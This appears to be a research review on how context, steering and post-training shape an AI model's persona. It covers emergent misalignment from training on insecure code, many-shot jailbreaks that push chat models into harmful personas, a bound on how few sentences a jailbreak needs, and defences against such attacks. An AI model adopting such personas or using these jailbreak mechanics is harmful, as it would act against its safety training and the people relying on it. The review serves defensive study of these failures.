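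To separate these causes, researchers can have base and post-trained models continue the same text. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of British texts of many kinds and compared the continuations with what the authors had actually written. Software counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary and combined them into six scales, such as how narrative or how informal a text is. For each scale, the researchers calculated

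$$b=\frac{\text{average of (real continuation − model's continuation)}}{\text{standard error of (second half − first half) in the real texts}}$$

The denominator accounts for how much people's own style shifts within a text. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the real continuations, with an overall shift about as large as the difference between the two halves of the human texts. The post-trained version failed completely on some texts. When continuing a memoir about the word "hope", the base model kept the memoir's plain, reflective voice, while the post-trained GPT-4.5 wrote of "deep, soul-sustaining hope".

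Abbas summarises another study of 500-word continuations, in which base Llama models also resembled human writing more than their post-trained versions did. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' comparison of simulated conversations.

These results concern kinds of writing rather than individuals. Two memoirists could get the same scores on all six scales and still be easy to tell apart. The formula also averages over all the texts, so if a model makes one text too formal and another too informal, the errors cancel out. A low score therefore means the model has no overall bias, but individual continuations may still not match their authors.

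*Narrative Flattening* (2026) follows one model, OLMo 32B, through successive stages of post-training. At each stage the model continued the same 3,500 stories from four cut points, five times each. The study concludes that post-training reduces variation in theme, emotion and style. Only the later versions received instructions with the story, so the instructions may account for some of the difference.

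Post-training therefore probably causes a good part of the gap below the floor. A direct test would have a base model continue texts by hundreds of individuals after 50, 200 and 800 words, and score the continuations against each person's ceiling and floor. No one appears to have published such a test.

The closest evidence on short prompts comes from chat models. *Catch Me If You Can?* added the opening of the real text, at most 50 words, to the five samples. This raised the share of blog continuations that an AI detector classified as human from 9% to 22%, but attribution to the right blogger became slightly less accurate. The opening apparently made the text more human without making it more like that blogger's. Sawant found that replacing the neutral summary with the first sentence of the real post raised the judge's same-author rate from 22% to 50%, even with no other samples. The judge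 may only have been responding to the sentence's vocabulary, since 50% is well above its rate for real posts.

With longer prompts, the kind of text matters. Abbas used a style embedding to compare the first 500 words of a real text with two continuations, one by the author and one by a chat model. The author's continuation was more similar to the opening only 55% of the time for academic prose, barely better than guessing, but every time for podcast transcripts.

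### How the model's own words become evidence

Each word a model writes becomes part of its context, so chance affects which writer it ends up imitating, as in the garden example. To see how much, suppose a prompt could have been written by either of two people, and a base model gives Ann a 70% probability and Ben 30%. The only difference between them is that 80% of Ann's sentences are short, compared with 20% of Ben's.

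The model writes a short sentence with probability 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 62%. If it does, the probability of Ann rises to 0.56 / 0.62 = 90%. If it writes a long one, the probability of Ann falls to 0.14 / 0.38 = 37%. The next sentence follows these new probabilities, so a sentence length that comes up early by chance tends to become more likely afterwards.

After ten sentences, the model will assign more than 95% probability to Ann in 68% of its continuations and to Ben in 26%. In the other 6%, neither writer will be above 95%. These sentences give no new evidence about who wrote the prompt, because the model generated them itself, and its random choices helped determine which writer became more probable.

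A perfect reasoner would do exactly this. The average probability of Ann across all continuations stays at 70%, as the martingale property requires. But even a perfect base model would imitate Ann in only about 70% of its continuations. If Ben writes no more like Ann than any other stranger does, the average similarity of the model's continuations to Ann's writing would be about 0.72 on Sawant's scale, between the floor and the ceiling. A longer prompt would raise that average by making the model less likely to imitate Ben.

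Always choosing the most probable option doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the model would write a short sentence, assign Ann a higher probability and write another, until it had a page with no long sentences. Ann writes a long one every fifth time, so the page would be a caricature of her style. The measured effect is usually smaller. Milička and colleagues found that most models had similar style profiles whether they sampled normally or always took the most probable token. GPT-3.5 in its text-completion mode was an exception. Its results were very good with normal sampling but almost the worst of all when it always took the most probable token.

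Real models may also be too strongly influenced by recent words. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared conversational replies from people, five base models and the post-trained versions of those models. All ten models stayed closer to the preceding text than people did, in both vocabulary and meaning. An article in Scientific American suggests that chatbots may develop their distinctive styles partly because the words they have already used influence the words they use next. If a base model does this, one chance phrase could affect the rest of a page more than it should, and the model would settle into imitating one writer before the text gave it enough evidence to do so.

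### Writers the model has never read

If a writer is absent from the training data, the model can get their style only from the context. Some habits, such as never using capital letters, are visible within one sentence, but a preference for an uncommon word takes much longer to appear.

Suppose an unknown writer uses "upon" three times per thousand words, as Hamilton did, while similar writers average 0.5. Suppose also that a perfect reasoner gives this average the same weight as 2,000 words of evidence. After it reads *w* thousand words with *x* uses of "upon", its best estimate of the writer's rate is (1 + *x*) / (2 + *w*) uses per thousand words.

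| Length of sample | Average uses of "upon" | Average estimate per thousand words |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 words | 3 | 1.3 |
| 5,000 words | 15 | 2.3 |
| 20,000 words | 60 | 2.8 |

With a short sample, even a perfect reasoner that notices a writer's habit should write more like the typical author than the real writer does. A single "upon" in 200 words could easily be chance, so following it closely would make predictions worse on average.

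In *Catch Me If You Can?*, two samples come to roughly 640 words for most kinds of text, and ten come to roughly 3,200. By the same formula, the perfect reasoner's estimate would rise from 1.1 to 2.0 uses per thousand words over that range. The extra samples therefore contained usable evidence about habits of this kind, and the flat results for chat models suggest that either the models didn't use it or the scores didn't reflect it.

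A model that picks up too little from the context will write more like writers it already knows. In an extreme case, Milička and colleagues also gave models the first 500 words of Czech texts. Most of the base models failed to continue them, and either repeated fragments or switched to English, which is far more common in training data. Five hundred words are enough to identify the language, so these models must have been unable to keep writing it. An unfamiliar English stylist is a milder case, because the model knows the language but not the writer's combination of habits.

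A model becomes more likely to drift from the writer's voice as the text gets longer. After a 200-word sample and 800 words of its own, four-fifths of the model's context is its own writing. If each sentence had a 2% chance of permanently shifting the model to a more familiar voice, 64% of continuations would have shifted within 50 sentences, although nearly all would have begun well. A score based on the first paragraph would miss most of these failures.

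Developers can avoid relying on the context by changing the model's weights. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) edited a model's weights to imitate each of 30 authors from Project Gutenberg. Each edited model then had to continue five-word openings by its own author and by the other 29. It could continue another author's opening in its own author's style, because five words contain too little evidence to override a style built into the weights.

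## How many examples change the persona of a chat assistant?

Post-training builds a persona into a chat assistant's weights, but a long enough context can still override it. On yes-or-no questionnaires, small chat models began answering like a psychopath or a nihilist after fewer than 128 examples, and a larger model did so after a few. The number of examples needed depends on how improbable the new persona was at the start and how strongly the model updates on each example.

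### Post-training as a strong prior

Marks and colleagues treat post-training as evidence that updates a base model's probability distribution over personas. If developers train the model to give answer y to request x, personas that would have answered y become more probable, and the others less. For a helpful assistant A and some other persona B, we can write this as

$$\log_2\frac{p(A\mid\text{training, context})}{p(B\mid\text{training, context})}=\log_2\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}+E_{\text{training}}+E_{\text{context}}$$

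where each E is the evidence for A in bits. Within one conversation, the first two terms on the right are fixed, so together they act as a prior that the context has to outweigh.

Some odd results of further training are consistent with this. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example giving the number of US states as 38. A model trained to put security holes in code sometimes gave answers that expressed a wish to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code, presumably because doing what a user asks reveals little about the assistant's character.

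The prior seems to apply mainly to chat-formatted text. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 "Please write me a poem about cats" without that formatting, it continued the text as a programming notebook, as a base model might. A few formatting tokens therefore provide much of the evidence that an assistant is speaking.

But post-training can also affect what other speakers say. In one test, a user tosses a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a harmful request, and the model has to continue the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an 88% probability to the result that led to the puzzle and 1% to the other. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave each about 50%. A change in the probabilities of different assistant personas doesn't explain why a coin would land the way the assistant prefers, so Marks and colleagues consider it too strong to say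 that post-training only changes those probabilities.

### Objections to the persona account

A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post objected that their theory could just as easily have explained the opposite results. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so a model that stayed friendly after such training would also have seemed to fit the theory. One of the authors replied that the relevant comparison is with the model before training. If 1% of programmers are malicious and they write such code ten times as often as the others, seeing the code raises the probability that its writer is malicious from 1% to 9%. The author also estimated that about a sixth of the training examples give every user full access to a file without being asked, which is hard to attribute to carelessness. The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away, but still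 wanted predictions made in advance.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment isn't a change of persona. They trained six chat models on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, and tested them on 822 prompts from real users. The closer a prompt's activations were to those of the training data, measured before the harmful training, the more malicious the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. Models also became about half as misaligned when the same content appeared as code instead of advice.

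The persona account allows a model trained on harmful data to be evil in some contexts and not in others. A prompt unlike the harmful data may resemble the assistant's ordinary training, and so make the ordinary assistant more probable again. Li and colleagues reason instead that a model that had simply become an evil character should be evil everywhere.

Behaviour learned in one role also seems to spread more easily to the assistant when the two personas are similar. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained a model to behave in certain ways while playing a role, such as a competitor, and measured how far each behaviour stayed confined to that role. For cheating to obtain a reward, confinement measured 34.6 points. It fell to 2.0 when they first trained the competitor role to write like the default assistant.

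*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a LessWrong post, argues that the theory shouldn't apply directly to reasoning models because they do something different from simulating a persona. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could produce behaviour that no persona explains, though they saw no sign of this during 2025.

### The assistant axis

Models' activations also provide evidence about where the assistant persona comes from. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles. They collected 1,200 answers per role, kept those that expressed the role well enough, and averaged the activations. The roles differed mainly along a scale from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators and consultants. The models' ordinary assistant persona was almost at the consultants' end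 of this scale.

The researchers defined the assistant axis as the average activations of the ordinary assistant minus the average over the roles. Much of this axis seems to exist before post-training. When they ran the role-playing answers through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the main differences between roles were nearly identical to those in the post-trained model. They also added the axis to the activations of two base models and had them continue the words "My job is to". The continuations then described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose.

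Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detected emotional content equally well in base and post-trained models. Both results suggest that post-training uses distinctions between characters that the base model had already learned.

We can't tell from a position on the axis how many bits of evidence would move a model to another persona, because the position is not a probability. The main differences between roles also account for only 19–34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the content and grammar of the responses.

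### Counting the examples

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) measures how much evidence it takes to change a model's persona by varying the number of examples and the model's activations together. It uses five sets of 1,000 statements, one each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would say a given statement. For each persona, half the fitting answers are "yes" and half are "no", so a model can't match a persona by always answering "yes".

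The context contained up to 128 questions, each followed by the persona's answer as if the assistant had given it. The researchers then asked a new question and recorded the probability of the persona's answer, averaged over 100 random selections of examples. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They also used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. To find this vector, d, they subtracted the average activations for answers that don't fit the persona from the average for answers that do. They then added d, scaled by a multiplier m, at one layer while the model processed the text. A positive m pushes the model towards the persona, and a negative m pushes it away.

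### Deriving the curve

Bigelow and colleagues' model has two hypotheses, the persona c and everything else (c′). By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of c after N examples are the log prior odds plus the evidence from the examples.

If every example fits the persona and provides the same evidence, the total grows in proportion to N. Real models learn less from each further example, so Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence from the n-th example shrink as a power of n:

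$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A\,n^{-\alpha}\;\approx\;\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here A is the evidence from the first example, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the evidence shrinks. The approximation replaces the sum with an integral.

For steering, they assume that the log-odds of a persona depend linearly on how far the activations point along d. Adding m·d then changes the log-odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the context contains. A shift that doesn't depend on the text acts like a change in the prior. With b for the original log prior odds, the complete model is

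$$\log_2\frac{p(c\mid\text{context})}{p(c'\mid\text{context})}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The persona and its alternative are equally likely when the right side is zero, which happens at

$$N^{*}=\left[-\frac{b+a\,m}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Bigelow and colleagues use natural logarithms, but changing to bits only rescales a, b and γ.

### A worked example

Suppose the persona starts at odds of about one to a thousand (b = −10 bits), with γ = 2 bits and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds are −10 + 2√N. These values are invented to illustrate the shape of the curve.

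| Examples | Log-odds in bits | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.1% |
| 4 | −6 | 1.5% |
| 9 | −4 | 6% |
| 16 | −2 | 20% |
| 25 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 2 | 80% |
| 49 | 4 | 94% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.9% |

This is the same S-shaped curve that Arora and colleagues' formula gives. The answers hardly change over the first nine examples, then the probability rises from 20% to 80% between 16 and 36 examples, which looks like a sudden change of persona. Someone who tested the model with only four examples would probably conclude that examples don't change its persona.

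A question and answer of this kind take about 20 words, so 25 examples are about 500 words of context.

If the persona instead started at odds of one to a million, or −20 bits, it would need 100 examples to reach even odds. When α is 0.5, doubling the bits required quadruples the number of examples, because later examples provide less evidence. If every example provided 2 bits, 10 bits would take 5 examples and 20 bits would take 10.

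Steering that adds 4 bits reduces the number of examples needed from 25 to 9, while steering that subtracts 4 bits raises it to 49. Subtracting bits therefore changes the number of examples more than adding the same amount does.

### How well the model fits

The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each persona, using 29 steering strengths and 25 different numbers of examples. They repeatedly left out a few neighbouring strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

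Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because many of the probabilities are close to 1, and a formula that gets the flat parts right will score well. Predicting the point where the persona takes over is harder, and the correlations for it were 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. These predictions were for new steering strengths on a persona the formula had already been fitted to, so they don't show that it could predict the number of examples for a new persona.

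Bigelow and colleagues chose these questionnaires partly because the whole curve fits within 128 examples, so it isn't a discovery that fewer than 128 were enough. Narcissism crossed over later than the other personas and responded less to mild steering. The researchers suggest that its questions may carry a weaker signal of the persona, which would explain both results.

Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after a few examples, and the formula again predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.98. Such an early match is closer to how a perfect reasoner would behave. If a psychopath would give a certain answer to every question, and the ordinary assistant would give the same answer to 1% of them, each example provides 6.6 bits of evidence for the psychopath. Two examples would then overcome a prior of −10 bits. A perfect reasoner might be more cautious, because a user could also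 have invented a list of strange answers as a test.

Steering follows the formula only over a limited range. When steering is strong enough in either direction, the answers approach 50–50, even after many examples. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Steering and examples may also change different things inside the model. Bigelow and colleagues computed new steering vectors from contexts that already contained examples. When scaled to the same length as the original vector, the new vectors worked less well than the original. The formula requires the two effects to add together, but they don't need to share a mechanism.

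### What a questionnaire leaves out

Agreeing with a psychopath's statements is a limited imitation of a psychopath. A model could learn to pick the answers a psychopath would choose and still write its next essay in the assistant's usual voice. A questionnaire answer is one word long, so it doesn't show the character's sentence length, vocabulary or what the character would say unprompted.

The formula also fits a task without a persona. Bigelow and colleagues gave the model sentences from financial news with systematically wrong sentiment labels, which it had to learn to reproduce. The correlation was 0.96, although the model needed many more examples. The S-shaped curve is therefore a general feature of learning from context, and finding one doesn't show that a model has adopted a character.

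All the examples in each context agreed with one another, which is unusual in real writing. Most of the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. All of them were post-trained, so the experiment can't show how much of the prior came from post-training. Arora and colleagues' comparison of Llama's base and post-trained versions is better evidence for that. A base model can also imitate far more than two personas.

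### A role, a set of examples or a steering vector

A named role, like a byline, usually sets a persona in far fewer words than examples do, if the model has already learned the character. Li and colleagues compared an instruction to be evil, eight examples of evil answers, and training on insecure code. Another model scored the answers to ordinary prompts for malice from 0 to 100.

| Method | Average malice score | Average correlation with distance | Range over four models |
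|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 | −0.66 to 0.69 |
| Training on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
| Eight examples | 17.5 | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.77 |

The instruction had almost three times the effect of the eight examples. Part of its advantage may come from the model's training to follow instructions, which would help even if the model inferred nothing about a character.

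Li and colleagues read the correlations as further evidence that emergent misalignment differs from a change of persona. But they measured distance from the insecure code, which was not used in the instruction or the examples, so there was no reason to expect a prompted persona to be most evil near that code. The correlations are also averages across models that differed widely. With the evil instruction, Olmo showed about the same correlation as it did after training on the code.

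A named role often changes only part of the assistant's behaviour. Lu and colleagues found that models asked to be a lawyer or a debugger typically took on the work but still described themselves as AI models. When Qwen 3 32B was told that it was a debugger and asked its name, it gave its real name. When the researchers also steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often made the models mystical or theatrical rather than better at the role.

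Steering can also target a single trait. In 2025, Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method turns a written description of a trait into a direction in the activations. Like Bigelow and colleagues, they subtract one average from another, this time using answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite. Researchers can add the vector to strengthen the trait, subtract it to suppress the trait, or measure how far the activations already point along it. Marks and colleagues report that instructions, examples and further training all move models along these vectors, for traits such as malice and flattery. Researchers could therefore use a persona vector as a common scale to work out how many examples have the same effect as one sentence of instruction.

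The scale would need checking in each setting, since the direction for a trait may differ between them. Li and colleagues found that the misalignment directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but the direction from a model trained on insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

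Steering uses no context and works from the first word, but it requires access to the model's activations. Examples work without that access and can define a character that has no name.

### Narrow examples and a wider change of character

A few examples about one subject can also change how a model behaves on other subjects. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice, either about money or about extreme sports. They then asked it 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects such as philosophy and wishes.

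About 30% of the new answers were misaligned when the advice appeared as examples of the assistant's own answers, compared with less than 1% when the same advice appeared as documents to consult. The difference appeared with all ten sets of examples. On the 35 questions furthest from money, physical risk and similar topics, the financial examples still produced misaligned answers 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the documents.

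This makes sense if the model is inferring who is speaking. Bad advice in the assistant's own voice is evidence about the assistant, but a document by somebody else is weak evidence because it is roughly equally likely whatever the assistant is like. Hu and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in their attribution test, where a writing sample was more useful when a sentence stated that the next text had the same author.

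The effect on unrelated questions also suggests that the model gave some probability to a speaker with bad intentions or little concern for others. If it had inferred an otherwise decent assistant with poor financial judgement, its remarks on philosophy should have stayed the same. We can't tell from the average rate whether the model adopted a thoroughly bad character in about a third of its answers or a mildly bad one in all of them.

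Explicitly asking the model to continue the style of the earlier text greatly increased the effect, even for the documents. Following an instruction can therefore produce a similar result, so inference from the examples is not the only possible explanation. The difference between examples and documents was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in several other models. Eight examples may have been too few to overcome those models' priors, or the models may treat such examples differently.

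### Drift in long conversations

A role set at the start of a conversation tends to fade. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven chat models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user made practical requests, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and added the same test questions.

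The models gradually lost the characters' knowledge and style, and broke character more often. This happened faster with the practical requests. The models' answers to a personality test also moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no role. The longest conversation had about 110,000 tokens, well within that model's limit, so the role description was still in the context.

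A request for shortbread is some evidence that an ordinary assistant is speaking, and each ordinary answer adds more. But the models also drifted during the interviews, where the questions were written to bring out the character. By the martingale property, a perfect reasoner's own words wouldn't push it steadily towards one persona, so something else must contribute. One proposed cause, described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the model's attention to the opening instructions weakens as the conversation grows.

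The default assistant can also drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also discusses the idea that post-training leaves the assistant's character underspecified, so the model has to fill it in from patterns in its training data.

Lu and colleagues followed conversations of up to 15 turns between three models and simulated users. The models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when users wanted help with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

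The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's next position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If the persona depended mainly on evidence from the whole conversation, the latest message should predict the model's position less well. The result isn't conclusive, because each message also reflects what came before it. But it suggests that some of what looks like gradual drift is the model responding to a change of subject. If so, a question about code might bring the assistant persona back within a single turn.

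## What follows for jailbreaks and for defences against them?

Context can also shift a chat assistant into a persona that its developers tried to train away. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model act against its safety training, such as by answering a request it should refuse. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) confirms that a long series of examples of unwanted behaviour can jailbreak a model, and that the effect grows predictably with the number of examples. If the examples work by changing the model's estimate of who is speaking, developers can either make the unwanted persona less probable at the start or make the examples less convincing. The second defence can protect against much longer contexts than the first.

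### A limit on suppressing a persona

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that making an unwanted persona rare can't rule out jailbreaks, under certain conditions. They split a model's distribution over texts into an ill-behaved part, with prior ρ, and a well-behaved part. They assume that each further sentence typical of the ill-behaved part provides at least β bits of evidence for it on average, however many sentences came before. Some text must do at least as well as the average, so there is a text of about

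$$n=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{\rho}+\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}+2\right)$$

sentences after which the whole model behaves almost as badly as its ill-behaved part. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1, and ε is the remaining gap in the average score.

Suppose the persona has a prior of one in a million, each sentence provides 5 bits of evidence, and ε is 0.01. Six sentences are then enough. If training lowers the prior a millionfold, to one in a trillion, ten sentences are enough. This is only four more because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the prior.

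By the same arithmetic, some common precautions increase the amount of text a jailbreak needs. If a developer generates 1,000 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the jailbreak needs 10 more bits of evidence, or two more sentences in this example. A protective system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the context) raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's early refusals also count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user has to supply more text than in a single message.

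Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the original's ill-behaved part. Their estimates implied that about three sentences would be enough to change the model's behaviour, which was close to what they observed. A protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. However, the stand-in was a separate model and may not resemble anything inside the original.

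When they repeated the experiment with the base model, β was about five times smaller. They conjecture that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from the assistant's usual behaviour. To illustrate with invented numbers, a base model might give a persona a prior of one in a thousand, and each sentence in the prompt might add 2 bits of evidence for it, so five sentences would bring it to even odds. After post-training, the prior might be one in a trillion and each sentence might add 10 bits. The persona would then start out a billion times rarer, but four sentences would bring it to even odds.

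### Do the assumptions hold?

Any distribution over texts can be split into two parts, and conditioning on the start of a text then changes their weights exactly according to Bayes' rule, so the theorem doesn't require a model to be good at Bayesian reasoning. The demanding assumptions are about how the two parts behave.

The ill-behaved part must keep some probability. It almost certainly does, because language models give every possible token a probability above zero, but that probability can be too small to matter. At 5 bits per sentence, a prior of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would take about 200 sentences to overcome. The ill-behaved part must also stay bad after any text, including its own apologies. A model could give some probability to every harmful sentence without containing a persona that consistent.

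The evidence also has to keep coming at a steady rate. In the questionnaire experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, later examples provided less evidence than earlier ones, although the total kept growing. If the evidence from each example shrank faster, the total could have a ceiling. For example, if the first sentence provides 5 bits and each later one provides half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 10 bits, so a persona whose log-odds start below −10 bits would never reach even odds.

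Wolf and colleagues note that limiting the length of the context could in theory protect a well-trained model. But at the rates they estimated, a few sentences are enough for a jailbreak, so no practical limit would help. A limit would be useful only if each sentence gave the model very little evidence about which persona to imitate.

The theorem describes a model with fixed weights, but developers can change β as well as ρ by further training. If they teach a model that a good assistant may appear after a long run of bad answers, those answers no longer distinguish a good assistant from a bad one.

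### Lowering the prior or weakening the evidence

Suppose an unwanted persona starts with log-odds of −20 bits and each example adds 2 bits. Ten examples bring it to even odds. Lowering the prior by another 10 bits raises that number to 15. Keeping the prior at −20 bits but halving the evidence from each example raises it to 20, and if the examples provide no evidence, no number of them is enough.

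Arora and colleagues' Bayesian formula suggested that ordinary post-training mainly lowers the prior. In earlier work on long runs of examples, fine-tuning likewise raised the model's initial resistance but didn't change how quickly further examples reduced it. Ackerman and Panickssery tried two defences intended to change that rate in Llama 3.1 8B.

One defence was to remove the markers in the user's input that label text as the assistant's. Without them, the examples should be weaker evidence about the assistant, like the documents in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The other defence was to fine-tune the model on about 4,000 texts, including long runs of bad answers followed by a good one, ordinary conversations, and number sequences to complete. The table shows the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the longest runs of examples tested.

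| Defence | Harmful requests, set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Insulting the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 71% | 79% | 4% |
| Markers removed | 99% | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Both | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

To measure the rate, the researchers plotted the negative log-probability of a bad answer against the number of examples, on logarithmic scales. The line's starting height roughly corresponds to the prior, and its slope to the evidence from the examples. For insults, the slope was −0.013 both with and without the markers, so removing the markers made insults less likely, but further examples still raised their likelihood at the same rate. Fine-tuning changed the slope to +0.001, so more examples no longer made insults more likely.

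The slope persisted in some cases after fine-tuning, and was still −0.011 on the first set of harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that failures would begin at about 32,000 tokens, four times the maximum context length in their experiments. Many models accept contexts longer than that, so this amount of training might not protect them.

A model that ignored all examples would resist this kind of jailbreak but lose much of its usefulness. The fine-tuned model still learned an unexplained task from examples (labelling digits as odd or even) about as well as the original did. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on a standard conversation test, and the original scored 7.85, a difference that could easily be chance. It refused fewer harmless requests than the original. But in long, harmless conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the original model's reply better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned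 model's better 22% of the time. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists.

Ackerman and Panickssery did not test whether the fine-tuned model could still pick up a harmless persona from examples. Labelling digits requires learning a rule, but imitating a character requires treating earlier answers as evidence about the speaker, which the training discouraged. A model might still learn rules from examples but lose some of its ability to imitate characters.

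### Adding evidence for the assistant

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add examples of good behaviour to the context. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) treats these examples as negative terms in the log-odds of a harmful persona. The researchers tested seven models that accept text and images, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. Increasing the number of harmful examples led to more harmful answers in all seven, and mixing in good examples reduced the effect.

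The simplest version of the theory gives every example equal weight, which doesn't fit the results well. In the text-only tests of GPT-5.4, the first four examples raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 1.8 bits, and the next eight together added only 1.1. The inputs also contained deliberate distortions, so the failures weren't all due to evidence about a persona.

Good examples take up context and can make a model too cautious. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a separate detector to estimate the risk of each request. They added good examples only when the risk was uncertain, and could refuse the riskiest requests outright. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 53–59% to 24–28%, while the average score on ordinary tasks fell from 72.1 to 71.5. Adding good examples to every request gave less protection and lowered the score to 70.3.

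*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding one refusal after the user's request greatly reduces successful attacks. This could be because a refusal provides much more evidence than a bad answer. If a good assistant would refuse 99% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time, a single refusal provides about 10 bits of evidence for the good assistant, enough to cancel 20 bad answers that each provide half a bit for the bad one.

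Chen and colleagues explain the result differently. They argue that processing the examples resembles a temporary round of fine-tuning, and that a refusal has an unusually strong effect in the opposite direction. Their mathematics relies on approximations, and the two explanations could describe the same behaviour at different levels.

A model's own refusals may protect it in the same way. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools over long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol initially refused in 81% of hostile runs and later gave way in only 4% of all runs. This fits Wolf and colleagues' account of conversations, but the model may also have kept recognising the same harmful request whether or not its earlier refusal was in the context.

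### Examples alongside a defensive system prompt

Developers sometimes combine a defensive system prompt with examples of good answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. They used two prompts, a role prompt that described the model as a safe assistant and a task prompt that described its task as giving safe answers. They added either three ordinary questions and answers or three refusals of harmful requests, then tried six known jailbreaks. The table gives the average share of safe answers from five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one of which wrote out its reasoning before answering.

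| Prompt and models | No examples | Ordinary examples | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt, four models without reasoning | 96.0% | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| Role prompt, reasoning model | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% |
| Task prompt, four models without reasoning | 94.6% | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Task prompt, reasoning model | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

Adding examples to the role prompt changed individual models' share of safe answers by between +4.5 and −13.2 percentage points. With the task prompt, the range was +4.7 to −21.2. Wang and colleagues recommend combining examples only with role prompts, but the support for this is weak because the gains depend on leaving out the reasoning model. Across four sets of test questions, examples lowered safety by an average of 0.6 to 0.9 points with the role prompt and 3 to 4 points with the task prompt, and the results varied widely.

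Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. But both prompts told the model to refuse harmful requests, and both came before the examples, so it isn't clear why only one would lose attention. The persona account doesn't easily explain the difference either, because refusals should be evidence for a safe assistant under either prompt. Since the study used only three examples and small models, the safest conclusion is that good examples can weaken a defence, and developers need to test each combination.

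### Jailbreaks without a change of persona

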